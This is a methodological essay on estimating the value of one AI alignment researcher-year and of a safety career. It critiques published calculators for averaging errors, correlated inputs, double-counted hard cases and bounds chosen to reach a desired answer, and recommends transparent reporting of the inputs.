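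Reweighting can also test a prior. Open Philanthropy started with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. Updating on the failure to build it so far raised this to 21% if the first-year chance of success was 1 in 1,000, but to 67% if it was 1 in 10. Open Philanthropy considered the jump to 67% implausible and took it as a reason to reject such a high first-year chance. An alignment analyst can run the same test. With bounds of 1,000 and 11,000 researcher-years and a 20% prior that alignment is impossible, 10,000 researcher-years without a solution raise that probability to 86%. If the analyst finds that result absurd, the upper bound was too low.

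### From a researcher-year to a career

Someone choosing a career wants an estimate of the value of one person's work, and the best-known attempts to provide one have instructive flaws. Jordan Taylor's 2022 spreadsheet computed the value of a safety career under several profiles of opinion about AI and the long-term future, from very sceptical to much less so. Testing by profile is sensible. Taylor concluded that the career looked unimportant only under a fairly specific combination of confident beliefs.

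The weak step was dividing the field's chance of success by its headcount, which gives the average researcher's contribution instead of the contribution of one more researcher. The reply that pointed this out added that if disaster is likely with no effort, more probability remains to be distributed over the levels of effort above zero. In the terms used here, a lower default weight allows a larger middle weight.

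Taylor then added a correction in which each further researcher contributes exponentially less than the one before. He set the rate of decline by asking how much a field half the size would achieve. This works quite well for a single hire. In the running example, half of the 10,000 researcher-years would have given a 17.5% chance of success instead of 25%. Using that figure, the exponential correction reduces the average of 2.5 in 100,000 to 0.96 in 100,000, close to the box's 1.09.

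The same correction is badly wrong for a larger programme. An exponential decline has a finite total, so the chance of success could never exceed 31%, however large the field became, whereas the box reaches 50% at 100,000 researcher-years. The halving question is also easy to misread, because halving today's workforce does not halve the total research done by the deadline. If 10,000 researcher-years lie in the past and 15,000 more are due before the deadline, halving the workforce leaves 17,500, or 70% of the original total.

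*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) uses the same division. Its median case assumes a 50% chance that the field cuts extinction risk by 5 percentage points, and divides the expected reduction among 2,500 researchers working for five years, which gives 0.2 in 100,000 per researcher-year. If returns are logarithmic and 10,000 researcher-years have already been done, the average value of the 12,500 new researcher-years is 46% higher than the value of the one that follows them. The error is smaller than in Taylor's case because the division leaves out the productive early work.

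The same post's low case matters more. It uses a 1% chance of a 1-point reduction, shared among 10,000 researchers over 20 years. This lowers the chance per researcher-year by a factor of 4,000, although no single input changes by more than a factor of 50. In the running example's box, those 200,000 extra researcher-years would add 33 percentage points. The low case's expected gain is only 0.01 points, which amounts to setting m at 0.03%. Few people who wrote down "a 1% chance of a 1% decrease" would recognise that value of m as their view of how difficult alignment is.

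The illustrative 5–10% cut in risk per doubling, from the same reply to Taylor, was used again later. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) made 5% the default in a career calculator, while noting that nobody had measured it and that it was the input its author was least confident about. The three profiles show how much that single number leaves out.

| | Optimist | Middle view | Pessimist |
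|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure at z | 11% | 57.5% | 94% |
| Percentage points gained from doubling z | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Cut in the remaining risk per doubling | 25% | 6.5% | 1.6% |

Only the middle view falls in the 5–10% range. Applying a 5% cut to everybody would make a researcher's value proportional to the remaining risk, so the pessimist would value the work more than eight times as highly as the optimist, whereas in the profiles the pessimist values it least. People who expect disaster because alignment is hard should usually also expect less from each doubling, but a calculator with separate menus for risk and progress lets them overlook that connection.

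Hazem adds a step the formula lacks, which is to estimate how many researcher-years one person contributes. A study of Norwegian universities found that the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average each. The calculator therefore counts each of a newcomer's first two years as 0.3 of a researcher-year and each of the next two as 0.7, so a student who graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years before AGI contributes about 1.7 researcher-years.

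The new hire may also displace somebody else. Cotton-Barratt had already insisted that the value of extra investment is the difference between what happens with it and without it. Hazem assumes that 30% of the new hire's work is additional and calls this a judgement. That reduces the career to about half a researcher-year. On the middle view, the career then adds 0.28 in 100,000 to the chance of success and is worth $2.8 million, compared with $19.5 million for 3.6 full researcher-years.

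A commenter on the calculator suggested that safety research could do harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The threshold model excludes this possibility. In the discussion, Hazem suggested a 90% chance that the work lowers risk and a 10% chance that it raises risk by the same amount, which would lower the estimate by a fifth. If the chance of raising risk were 50%, the expected value would be zero, and above 50% it would be negative. No choice of m, z or bounds in the threshold model can produce a negative value.

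### How the test goes wrong

Multiplying averages is safe only when the inputs are independent. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two puzzles goes into a sealed box. One pays $1,000, but a solver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it within an hour. The other pays $1, and nearly everybody solves it. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about 50%, so the product of these averages is about $250. But an hour's work is worth only about $1, because the larger prize always comes with the puzzle that is much harder to solve.

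Deadlines can link the inputs of an alignment estimate in the same way. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to come early, at a total (z) of 10,000 researcher-years, or late, at 100,000. Suppose also that m is only 10% if it comes early, because people have no time to test most methods safely, and 90% if it comes late. With the running example's bounds, multiplying the average m by the average of 1/z gives 0.30 in 100,000. Calculating each case separately gives 0.11 and 0.10 in 100,000, so the correct average is about 0.10. An analyst who draws each input independently from its own range, as many simulations do, makes the same mistake, even if thousands of draws produce a smooth curve.

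With the pessimist's profile, the risk is counting the hardest cases twice. Its box extends to 1 billion researcher-years, which already includes cases that need more work than any plausible field could supply, so the 69% outside the box must mean "impossible" or "more than 1 billion". If the pessimist's 69% also included everything above an Apollo-sized 3.5 million researcher-years, the box has to stop there. The marginal chance is then 0.37 in 100,000 instead of 0.22, almost the same as the optimist's.

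A broader definition of success can inflate the result even when the probabilities don't change. Suppose an analyst redefines solving alignment to include sharing the benefits of AI fairly, and judges this goal five times as valuable and five times as hard. Raising both difficulty bounds fivefold leaves the marginal chance at 1.09 in 100,000, so the value of a researcher-year rises from $10.9 million to $54 million for the same work. The analyst can avoid this by valuing only the outcome that the counted work could bring about and estimating the wider goal separately.

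It is also easy to choose bounds that give a desired answer. With m at 50%, somebody who wants a researcher-year to be worth $20 million needs an upper bound about 12 times the lower one. They could defend bounds of 3,000 and 36,500, since technical staff at safety organisations have done about 3,000 researcher-years, and ten times the lowest count of all past work is 36,000. The calculation would then only restate its author's opinion. The 30% test catches this case because these bounds put 46% of all belief in one factor of ten, but it wouldn't catch a sceptic who widened the bounds or lowered m to get a lower value.

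Writing the bounds down first helps, and so does having someone else choose them. A better check is to compare the estimate with a separate judgment. The middle view implies that another 10,000 researcher-years would raise the chance of success from 42% to 46%. Someone who has worked in the field can consider what those researchers would do and whether that gain sounds right. If that person would have guessed a gain of one percentage point, or fifteen, the formula and the intuition disagree, and at least one of them needs more work before anyone relies on the result.

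Ordinary mistakes can change the estimate more than varying any input in the ranking does. In May 2026 a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety told Hazem that the calculator's default for the risk of an AI catastrophe, 0.75%, was wrong, and that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The AGI forecast that the post attributed to the group in January 2026 didn't exist. Hazem had probably not checked the risk figure while finding sources with Claude, and now recommends that users enter their own. Because the estimated benefit is proportional to this risk, the mistake changed it about 33-fold.

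Readers can find such problems by checking whether the results change in proportion to the inputs. The post's headline result is about $5 million a year in equivalent donations, which falls to $2.5 million when the risk is halved, as expected. But when the cut per doubling falls from 5% to 3%, the post reports $1 million. A proportional model would give about $3 million for that change alone, or $1.5 million for both changes together, so something else must have changed as well.

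A published estimate should give readers what they need to repeat that check: z with its unit and deadline, both bounds, all the weights with the date they refer to, and the assumed chance of recognising a solution. Each should have a source or be labelled a guess. For the middle view, the result could read, "A researcher-year is worth $5.4 million if nobody could recognise a solution and $9.4 million if everybody could, but less than $300,000 if the middle weight is under 2.8%."
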